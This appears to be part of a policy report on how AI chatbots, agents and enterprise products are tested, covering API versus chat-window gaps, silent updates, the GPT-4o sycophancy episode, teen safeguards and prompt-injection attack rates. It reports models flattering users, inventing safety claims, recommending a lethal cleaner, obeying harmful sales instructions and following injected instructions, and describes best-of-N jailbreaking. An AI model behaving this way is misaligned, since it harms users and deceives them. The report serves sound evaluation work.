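Selling a feature only to the top tier can be a safety measure, because the price keeps the first group of users small and a cap on queries limits what each person can do. A small group can still reveal rare faults. If a hypothetical 20,000 subscribers each used the tool 30 times, the one-in-100,000 fault from the earlier example would turn up about six times.

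A high price does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because it screens people only by their ability to pay, and an attacker needs just one account. Requiring organisations to apply for access, as Anthropic does with Mythos, is a better approach to that risk. A company that releases a feature to its top tier first should therefore finish testing it for severe and irreversible harm before anyone can buy it.

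Deep research came fairly close to a proper staged release. OpenAI reports that it tested for severe risks first, limited the number of queries, monitored use and did more testing before it widened access. But its conditions for the next stage were vague, and the first customers had no test results to read. OpenAI barely staged the release of o3-pro. Pro and Team users and API customers got it on the same day, with Enterprise and Edu users due to get it a week later.

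## Whether test results hold for the product people use

Using an ordinary version's test results to judge Pro assumes that the two versions behave alike. Testing through the API assumes that the chatbot behaves the same there as in the chat window. In 2026, two research groups checked the second assumption by sending identical prompts through both.

### The same questions through the API and the chat window

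Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues at Stanford University compared the two routes for seven systems: GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the Fast and Thinking modes of Gemini 3 Flash. They used nine benchmarks and asked each system every question five times by each route.

They tried to keep everything except the route the same. They sent both copies of each question within seconds of each other, in case the company updated the model in between. In the chat window, they started a new conversation for each question, with memory and personalisation off. They also switched off tools such as web search. They couldn't do this in Gemini, so they told the model not to search.

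All seven systems scored lower in the chat window. The gap averaged 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6) and ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini's Thinking mode to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The table shows the average score of the seven systems on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 98.7% | 97.0% |
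| HellaSwag | Completing everyday scenarios | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| AITA | Sycophancy | 79.1% | 67.2% |

The bias test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people from different social groups. Six of the seven systems scored lower in the chat window than through the API. The exception was GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored 93.9% in the chat window and 91.5% through the API.

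The gap was by far the largest for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The test uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all chosen from cases where readers sided with the writer. Each post is paired with a version told from the other side, in which the writer is in the wrong. A system fails if it takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of these pairs through the API and 44.2% in the chat window. Without this test, the average gap across the benchmarks would be about 2.4 points.

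The chat window was also less consistent than the API. When Wang and colleagues compared two runs of the same question, the result changed between right and wrong in 5.2% of comparisons in the chat window and 3.1% through the API. Anyone testing a chatbot in the chat window should therefore repeat each question more often than they would through the API.

Hidden instructions are an obvious possible cause, so the researchers added publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests. This brought consistency close to the chat window's level but hardly changed the accuracy gap. On the sycophancy test, GPT-5.4 Thinking's score fell to 73.4%, close to its 75.6% in the chat window, but Claude Opus 4.6's score rose to 88.0%, even further from its 68.1% in the chat window. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Changing how randomly the model picks its words made no significant difference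 to accuracy, and changing how long it could reason mattered in only one of eight comparisons.

The experiment's main limit is that the researchers couldn't confirm that the chatbots and the API served the same version of each model. If ChatGPT was running a slightly different GPT-5.4 from the one in the API, part of the gap comes from that difference and not from the rest of the product. They also tested only one subscription per company (ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro), so the gap may differ on other plans. Whatever the cause, API scores did not accurately describe what these subscribers got.

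### What this implies for dangerous-capability tests

None of the nine benchmarks tests whether a model can help with weapons or hacking. If those abilities follow the same pattern, an API test would slightly overstate what a person could get from the chat window, which is safer than understating it.

But Wang and colleagues had switched off the tools, and the pattern could easily reverse with them on. A chatbot that can search the web and run code may do more than the same model can through an API without tools, so a company that tests only the latter could underestimate what the product can do.

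Subtracting 3.4 points from a biology or hacking score wouldn't reliably correct it either. Most of the benchmark questions are short, while a cyberattack can take dozens of steps, and small differences in accuracy add up. If one mistake ruins a 30-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 74% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 40%. Real models can often correct their mistakes, so the true effect is probably smaller, but a difference of a few points on a school mathematics test is little help in estimating it.

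### Questions about suicide

There is more direct evidence about refusals. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama 30 questions about suicide. They asked each chatbot every question 100 times through the API and 100 times through the consumer app, which gave 30,000 answers. Clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly.

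The models gave direct answers to the highest-risk questions 24.8% of the time through APIs but only 4.6% of the time in the consumer apps. For questions one risk level lower, the rates were 80.1% and 48.4%. The models answered nearly all the low-risk questions directly in both settings.

Some products didn't fit the pattern. Gemini answered directly slightly more often in its app than through the API. ChatGPT's app was stricter than its API across all 30 questions combined, but on the most dangerous ones the app gave 35 direct answers in 600 attempts and the API gave one, so a tester who used only the API would have seen almost no direct answers to those questions.

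A content filter may explain that record. Cantor and colleagues reached OpenAI's model through Microsoft's cloud service, and Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft adds a filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Cantor and colleagues checked Amazon's cloud service against Anthropic's own API for some prompts, but they don't describe checking Microsoft's service against OpenAI's API.

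When the user disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok always answered directly through the API and never did in the app. The lower rate doesn't show that the app is safer, because direct answers can include good advice, such as calling a crisis line.

The apps were therefore mostly stricter about suicide than the API, while the Stanford researchers found the chat windows more sycophantic. A likely explanation is that companies have built specific safeguards against helping with suicide, whereas flattery is hard to filter. Tests through the API can thus overstate a product's suicide risk and understate its sycophancy.

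### Free and paid ChatGPT

The product also varies with what the customer pays. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues tested three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025: the free one that needs no account, the default for paying users (GPT-5 Auto) and the previous paid default (GPT-4o). They wrote 79 prompts that reflected symptoms of psychosis, such as paranoia or delusions of grandeur, and 79 ordinary prompts for comparison. Clinicians who didn't know which version had produced each answer rated it completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

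With free ChatGPT, the odds of a worse rating were about 26 times as high for psychotic prompts as for ordinary ones (95% confidence interval 12 to 54). With GPT-5 Auto, the paid version, they were about 8.5 times as high (3 to 24). The difference between these odds ratios was statistically significant.

The odds ratio of 26 for ChatGPT's free version compares psychotic prompts with ordinary ones, not the free version with the paid one, as the headline of PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* could suggest. Odds also differ from rates. If, for illustration, both versions gave poor answers to 5% of ordinary prompts, odds ratios of 26 and 8.5 would mean poor answers to about 58% of psychotic prompts in the free version and 31% in the paid one.

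When the researchers analysed each version separately, the odds ratios were 43 for free ChatGPT, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5 Auto, with overlapping confidence intervals. One of them told PsyPost that the only meaningful difference was between the free version and paid GPT-5. They found no real difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, although OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer.

The experiment can't show why the free version did worse, since its model, hidden instructions or routing could all have played a part. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time a journal published the results. But most people use the free version, and JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* notes that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely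 to be poor. A company that tests only its paid version may therefore miss the users most at risk of this kind of harm.

### Silent updates

Even when a company tests the right product, the results can go out of date. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves and that the company doesn't disclose.

The Silent Updates Scorecard measures how well outsiders can follow changes to chatbots. It has 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total, including whether a company gives its versions fixed names, records changes in behaviour and identifies the version it tested. The nine providers averaged 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest at 23, followed by Cohere (22), Anthropic (20), Google (18), xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek (15 each), AI21 (12) and Meta (8). The scores measure disclosure, so a company with a high score may still sell an unsafe chatbot.

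Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but outsiders still can't match these results to the version customers get. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" without identifying the dated version OpenAI tested, while developers use dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic comes closest to making a match possible because it names a fixed version, but customers still have to trust that they get that version with the same instructions and filters used in testing.

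Chatbots are even harder to check. Abraham and Bucknall could compare a chatbot with an API for seven of the providers, and none of the seven discloses which dated version of the model its chatbot uses. Wang and colleagues therefore could not resolve the main doubt about their experiment.

Better version tracking is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model with a hash and keeps old versions available, so a tester can confirm that a model is identical to the one in an earlier test. A chatbot company would also have to track its hidden instructions and filters, which change more often than the model. Outsiders may also need permission to test, since six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

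One person scored all nine providers. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. Small differences, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Cohere, are therefore unreliable. The finding that no provider allows a full match is more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples wherever every provider had scored zero.

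Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague legal triggers such as "material change" with three more specific ones:

- **Capability:** if a change shifts benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters refusals or introduces a dangerous new ability, the company must evaluate the system again.
- **Drift:** if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount, the company must update its documentation.
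- **Components:** if the company changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing, the available tools or the computing budget, it must disclose this within a fixed period.

The component trigger would cover a new email connector, which most existing rules miss. The company would have to record the change publicly, but it would have to test the connector only if the connector also met the capability trigger. Companies may also be tempted to tune their models to any fixed set of prompts. The researchers suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

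### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an update that went wrong is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

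The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally had good results, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process included no test for it.

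Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had only these impressions as grounds for holding back the update, and launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. Users tend to rate a model highly if it has learned to please people too much, so the fault could easily look like an improvement in the test. A longer A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident. The expert testers had noticed something in the time they had, so the failure was mostly in what OpenAI measured and how it weighed the results. The company let signs of customer satisfaction outweigh a warning about the model's behaviour, which shows a less obvious kind of commercial pressure than a race to launch.

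By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first and announce even small changes. These are sensible remedies, but a sycophancy test also has to cover the chat window. A year later, GPT-5.4 Thinking still did nine points worse on the Stanford sycophancy test in the chat window than through the API.

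Under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, the update would probably have met the drift trigger, which requires only new documentation. The update would have required another evaluation only if it had also changed the model's refusals or benchmark scores enough.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, instructions, filters and interface features for users aged 13 to 17. It isn't a separate model, so testing the model alone can't show whether ChatGPT for Teens works.

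The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family media non-profit Common Sense Media, had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts before the launch. It repeated the same prompts afterward, for a total of more than 4,000, and published the results in October. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk".

Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

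| Response | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts, which could be chance. The drop in answers that named a hotline is harder to attribute to chance. Their share fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, though it rose from 4% to 58% on substance use.

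ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch. Before it, almost every answer to these prompts contained a question, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. If OpenAI cut follow-up questions so that teenagers would chat less, it also removed many of the questions that checked for danger. In one conversation about hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses the user preferred. OpenAI had relied on the same kind of feedback when it approved the GPT-4o update.

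Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and generally didn't provide methods of self-harm, and the clinicians considered much of its advice sound.

The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison, which is that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. OpenAI did update ChatGPT's models in August and September, so the new models could have caused some of the changes the institute observed. This doesn't affect the finding that ChatGPT missed about a quarter of the cases after the launch, whichever part of the product was responsible.

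OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

That objection partly holds for the parental alerts. The institute's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time, so the lack of alerts from them proves little. Others had been linked for longer and still produced no alert, but the institute doesn't say how many. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after this exchange, so parents who had relied on those pages wouldn't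 have known about the delay.

Philanthropy and industry both fund the institute, according to Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute*. The institute credits OpenAI with publishing its rules for younger users and promising to include tests of those rules in system cards. But the institute found no published safety results for individual features, such as how often the alerts work. Without those results, parents can't tell whether OpenAI tested the alerts before launch and found them reliable, or never ran a test like the institute's.

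## Enterprise editions and workplace agents: compliance checks and safety tests

A bank that wants thousands of subscriptions can refuse to sign until it gets the evidence it asks for, while parents have little power to make OpenAI publish its test results. Business customers ask for a lot of evidence, but mostly about who can see their data and much less about how the chatbot behaves.

### Security certificates and behaviour tests

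OpenAI's promises to business customers, last updated in January 2026, give a good idea of what those customers want. Customers own their data, and OpenAI encrypts it and doesn't train on it by default. Administrators decide which employees can use which features, and ChatGPT Enterprise customers choose how long OpenAI keeps their data. OpenAI has also completed a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor checks a company's controls for security and confidentiality. In December 2025, OpenAI added logs of administrators' actions and user logins, in files that nobody can alter. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise* says the product meets the retention, access and audit policies that "typically block adoption".

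Audit logs and access limits help with safety in a broad sense. Logs can show what an agent did before files disappeared, and access limits reduce what an attacker can reach through a connector. But SOC 2 auditors don't test whether a chatbot's answers are safe. A vendor with secure logins and encrypted connections could pass the audit even if its chatbot gave an employee lethal advice about mixing cleaning products.

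*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that enterprise platforms generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. It found, for example, that HubSpot documents compliance with SOC 2 and privacy laws for Breeze, its tool for building workplace agents. HubSpot also had a security firm try to break into Breeze, but published neither the method nor the results.

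### What 30 agent products disclose

The index covers 30 AI agents, products that can carry out tasks with limited human involvement. The researchers used language models to find 95 candidates, then applied three sets of conditions. A product had to work largely on its own, plan towards complex goals, change things in its environment and handle varied tasks. It had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. It also had to be important by at least one measure, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

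For each product, the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information as of December 31, 2025, using only public sources and corrections from the companies. Seven of them divided the work by subject, so that the same person recorded a given piece of information for every product, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. They disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 entries and settled these by discussion. The companies had four weeks to correct the results. About a quarter replied, but only four made substantive comments.

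Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), the risks the company evaluated, its internal results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

| Type of product | Products | Safety entries with no public information | Share |
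|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise agents | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 | 56% |

The developers of 25 of the 30 products disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. But only five products lacked a documented compliance standard. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

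The paper gives two different counts of products that have a system card for the agent itself and not just for its model. One passage lists four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), while another lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The sample entry for Claude Code may explain part of the difference, because it cites the Opus 4.5 model's system card, which has a section on misuse of agents. Even by the higher count, 26 products have no system card for the agent itself.

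The index records only what companies disclose, so it can't show how much they test. A vendor may have tested an agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or shown them only to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. The researchers didn't test the agents' behaviour themselves. The total of 135 is also a rough measure, since one of the eight fields is for known incidents, and an empty entry there could mean that there are none. The figure of 25 out of 30 is more useful here because it concerns safety results directly.

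An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems at the end of 2024. Only 7.5% had public information on internal safety evaluations, compared with 17% (five of 30) that disclosed results a year later. The first index included many academic projects, while the second concentrated on large companies and popular products, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more open.

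Enterprise agents may have the most gaps because several companies help make each one. Nearly all the indexed products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A platform such as HubSpot's adds tools and templates, and the business customer writes the instructions, connects its data and decides when the agent may act without approval. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither the platform nor the customer can fully see what the other contributed. Seven of the 13 enterprise products have documented guardrails that customers can set up but no documented sandboxing. The model developer's system card contains little information about the finished agent, and the customer may be the only one who could test that agent.

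### When the customer's instructions conflict with the user's safety

Although a vendor can't test instructions its customers haven't written yet, it can test how the model responds to bad instructions. Petrova and Burden (2026) tested eight models this way in *The Missing Red Line*, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

The researchers wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and commerce. In each, the model worked as a sales assistant with a list of products, and the products with the highest profit margins were the most likely to harm the user. In one scenario, a diabetic asked about a supplement high in sugar. Each scenario had five versions, for a total of 160. In the mildest version with a sales goal, the model's instructions were to help customers find suitable products. In the most extreme, they were to treat revenue as the only thing that mattered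 and to leave out any warning that might make the customer hesitate.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user over several turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (the tested model protected the user) to 10 (it fully obeyed the harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure. The table shows how often these failures occurred under the most extreme instructions.

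| Model | Healthcare | All five areas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 40% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 39% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 54% | 41% |

With no commercial goal in the instructions, the average score was 1.08, close to the best possible. Under pressure, the most common fault was invented safety information, such as a claim that doctors recommended a product. Grok told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor.

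In one case, Gemini was selling a cleaner that contained bleach, ammonia and hydrochloric acid. It wrote in its reasoning that the mixture could be lethal and would produce toxic gas, but still recommended the cleaner and told the user to pour it undiluted over every surface and close the door for at least 30 minutes. A refusal test limited to questions about whether these chemicals are safe to mix could easily miss this failure, because Gemini's reasoning already contained the correct answer.

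The "missing red line" of the title refers to the severity of the possible harm. Petrova and Burden rated each scenario from minor to critical. Ideally, models would disobey more readily as severity increases, but none did so significantly, and five became significantly more likely to obey. Claude behaved well throughout, so it had almost no room to improve. The pattern in the other models may also partly reflect the subject matter of the scenarios, because healthcare had the highest average scores for harmful compliance.

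Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and the best performer, so its score needs checking. Petrova and Burden also used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to score 450 conversations from related scenarios, and all three judges rated Claude models better by similar margins. Human scores for 100 conversations also agreed closely with Claude's (a correlation of 0.84). Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the human check was fairly small.

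The percentages are less certain than the ranking. The paper mentions more than 350 catastrophic conversations in one place and 500 in another. There were only seven healthcare scenarios, and no number of failures out of seven comes to 31%, so it is unclear how many conversations each rate is based on.

A bigger limitation is that the cases were simulated, and the user was another model trying to provoke failures. A real shop would be unlikely to stock the lethal cleaner, and its lawyers would object to the instructions. The rates therefore aren't estimates of how often customers of real businesses get dangerous advice. The conversations were also all in English, and newer models have replaced most of those tested.

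But some of the worst failures happened under little pressure. Under the mildest sales instructions, Grok coached a health influencer on promoting a supplement as a "natural insulin alternative" to followers with type 1 diabetes, who would die without insulin. Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old hide a trip to Syria from their parents, with a fake exchange programme and fake medical reports. Commercial instructions can't explain that failure, because the model had been instructed to put customers' safety first.

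Claude's score is encouraging for vendors, which can't check every customer's instructions, because it suggests that training can make a model resist bad ones. Running 160 short conversations also costs little compared with most of the tests in a system card. Testing through the API makes sense because businesses commonly use it to build assistants of this kind.

### What the vendor can see afterwards

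Vendors partly make up for the limits of testing by monitoring how customers use the product. Zero data retention, which many business customers want, makes this harder. When an API customer has this arrangement with OpenAI, the company doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. One exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for review and reporting.

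Filters can still check each request as it arrives, but they can miss attacks that are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. A filter that deletes each request immediately would not detect the repetition, but a system that stores requests could detect it long before the last one.

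Zero retention also limits testing before the next release, because OpenAI can't turn failed conversations from zero-retention customers into new refusal tests unless those customers share them. The tests may therefore miss problems that occur mostly in banks or hospitals.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ordinary Claude users noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Business customers with zero-retention terms had to give up either those terms or the best model. OpenAI saw a chance to win these customers, and in August Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to offer its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data.

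OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the method, called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI the category and severity of any problem, but not the conversation. OpenAI can then decide whether to act, and the customer can share the content if it wants to appeal. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider rollout in September.

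Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Retaining data for 30 days is still the default, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. The article called the change a reversal after less than three months. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the temporary zero-retention option is meant for customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. The company's real-time filters and usage rules still apply.

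Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the new system entered public beta in November. If the monitoring finds a suspicious pattern across conversations, it creates a report for the customer's security team, without including any prompts or answers. The monitoring can also detect an agent that goes beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking into an internal database.

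OpenAI's design sends the company a short signal about each problem, while the design in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". Anthropic's design should work well if an outsider has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to stop the attack and knows what normal use looks like. It works less well if the people who receive the flag are responsible for the misuse.

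Neither system replaces testing before release. Both may find faults in real use that no laboratory test covered. But the vendor can't read the conversation to find out why the model failed, so it would have to rely on the customer to send an example.

### Government editions

Some government customers get a model that behaves differently from the public one. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models for US national security agencies and says they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It also says they had the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, but its announcement gives no results, which could differ for a model that refuses less. Fewer refusals may be an improvement if the public model turns down legitimate work just because a document is marked secret. Testers would need to measure refusals of harmful and legitimate requests separately to find out, and few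 outsiders can test a model that runs only in classified systems.

Refusals are also separate from usage rules, which determine what a customer may do with the model. A model can refuse a use that the customer's contract permits, or help with one that it forbids. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allowed some government customers to use its less capable models for foreign intelligence analysis, but kept the bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious hacking.

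In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which covers classified systems, OpenAI says it isn't providing the military with "guardrails off" models. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI controls the filters and can update them, and some OpenAI staff with security clearances remain involved. OpenAI adds that other AI labs have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage rules, but it doesn't name them in that passage or give evidence.

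Contract documents obtained by The Intercept (2026) show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a special version of its model with "minimal refusal rates". The request doesn't prove that OpenAI delivered such a model. According to a second article in The Intercept (2026), the files cover military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and many are heavily redacted, so the public can't easily compare what each company agreed to.

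A vendor that keeps its restrictions can lose a customer like the Pentagon. In February 2026, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic was concerned about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while administration officials said that arguing with the company over individual uses was unworkable. By May, the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks but left Anthropic out because of the dispute, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026).

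### Whether business customers raise standards

Optimists can point to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic says it designed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The system is clearly an improvement for a bank that already had zero retention, because the older safeguards checked each request separately. Banks also have security teams that can investigate a flag properly, and many work under rules about who may see confidential documents.

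However, the new system lacks a safeguard that Anthropic's original rule included. Under 30-day retention, a small group of approved Anthropic staff could read flagged conversations. Customers who choose the fully automated option now review those conversations themselves. Whether business demand raised the standard therefore depends on whether those customers would otherwise have accepted the 30-day rule or stayed with an older model.

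Companies have mostly improved what their customers check. Anthropic's account of what customers asked for covers monitoring, data storage and who reviews the flags, but not how Anthropic tests a model's behaviour before release. This is one company's summary, and some customers surely do ask about such testing, but the account fits the index, in which compliance standards were far more common than published safety results.

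Vendors can reasonably leave some of the testing to customers. Only customers know what instructions they have written and which files their agents can read, and no vendor could test every combination. A large bank can hire people to run such tests, but a small clinic that sets up an appointment assistant from a template probably can't. The clinic may also assume that the vendor's certificates cover the assistant's behaviour.

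It would be better if the vendor tested the standard product with typical tools and with deliberately bad instructions, like those in Petrova and Burden's experiment, and gave customers the results. Customers would then test only what they had added. They could ask for the vendor's results during contract negotiations, when they now ask for a SOC 2 report.

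## Connectors, browsers and apps: attack tests before and after launch

A chatbot that only answers questions can at worst give a bad answer, which the user may not act on. Once it is connected to a mailbox, a browser or another company's app, it can cause damage directly, sometimes by following a stranger's instructions.

### Why connections need their own tests

Two connections that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as in the earlier example of a browser and a file store. An email connector can be dangerous on its own, because strangers can write to the mailbox and the chatbot may be able to read private messages and forward them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product with broader access, through a remote browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to services such as Google Drive.

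A test of the model alone can measure how often it follows a stranger's instructions, but not how much harm results. The harm depends on what the connector is allowed to read, whether the product needs the user's approval before it sends anything, and whether the chat window loads links automatically.

Browsers give attackers more ways to reach a chatbot. Anthropic points out that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script can carry malicious instructions, and that a browser agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

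### What the companies measured

When Anthropic first released its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, to a small group in August 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. It tested a later version with an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work. The test covered four models alone, with the old safeguards and with improved ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported a resulting success rate of 1%. The 11.2% and 1% figures come from different tests, so they don't show exactly how much the extension improved.

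The table shows results for 2026 releases. VentureBeat and The Decoder reported the Claude figures from Anthropic's system cards, and the other figures come from OpenAI. Where attackers had several attempts, the percentage is the chance that at least one succeeded.

| Release | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
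| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not comparable | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% with safeguards |
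| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Average per query | 0.21% |

Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks depended heavily on the product. The model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it worked through a graphical interface, nearly one in five attacks succeeded on the first attempt. Someone who saw only the coding result could have concluded that the model was immune.

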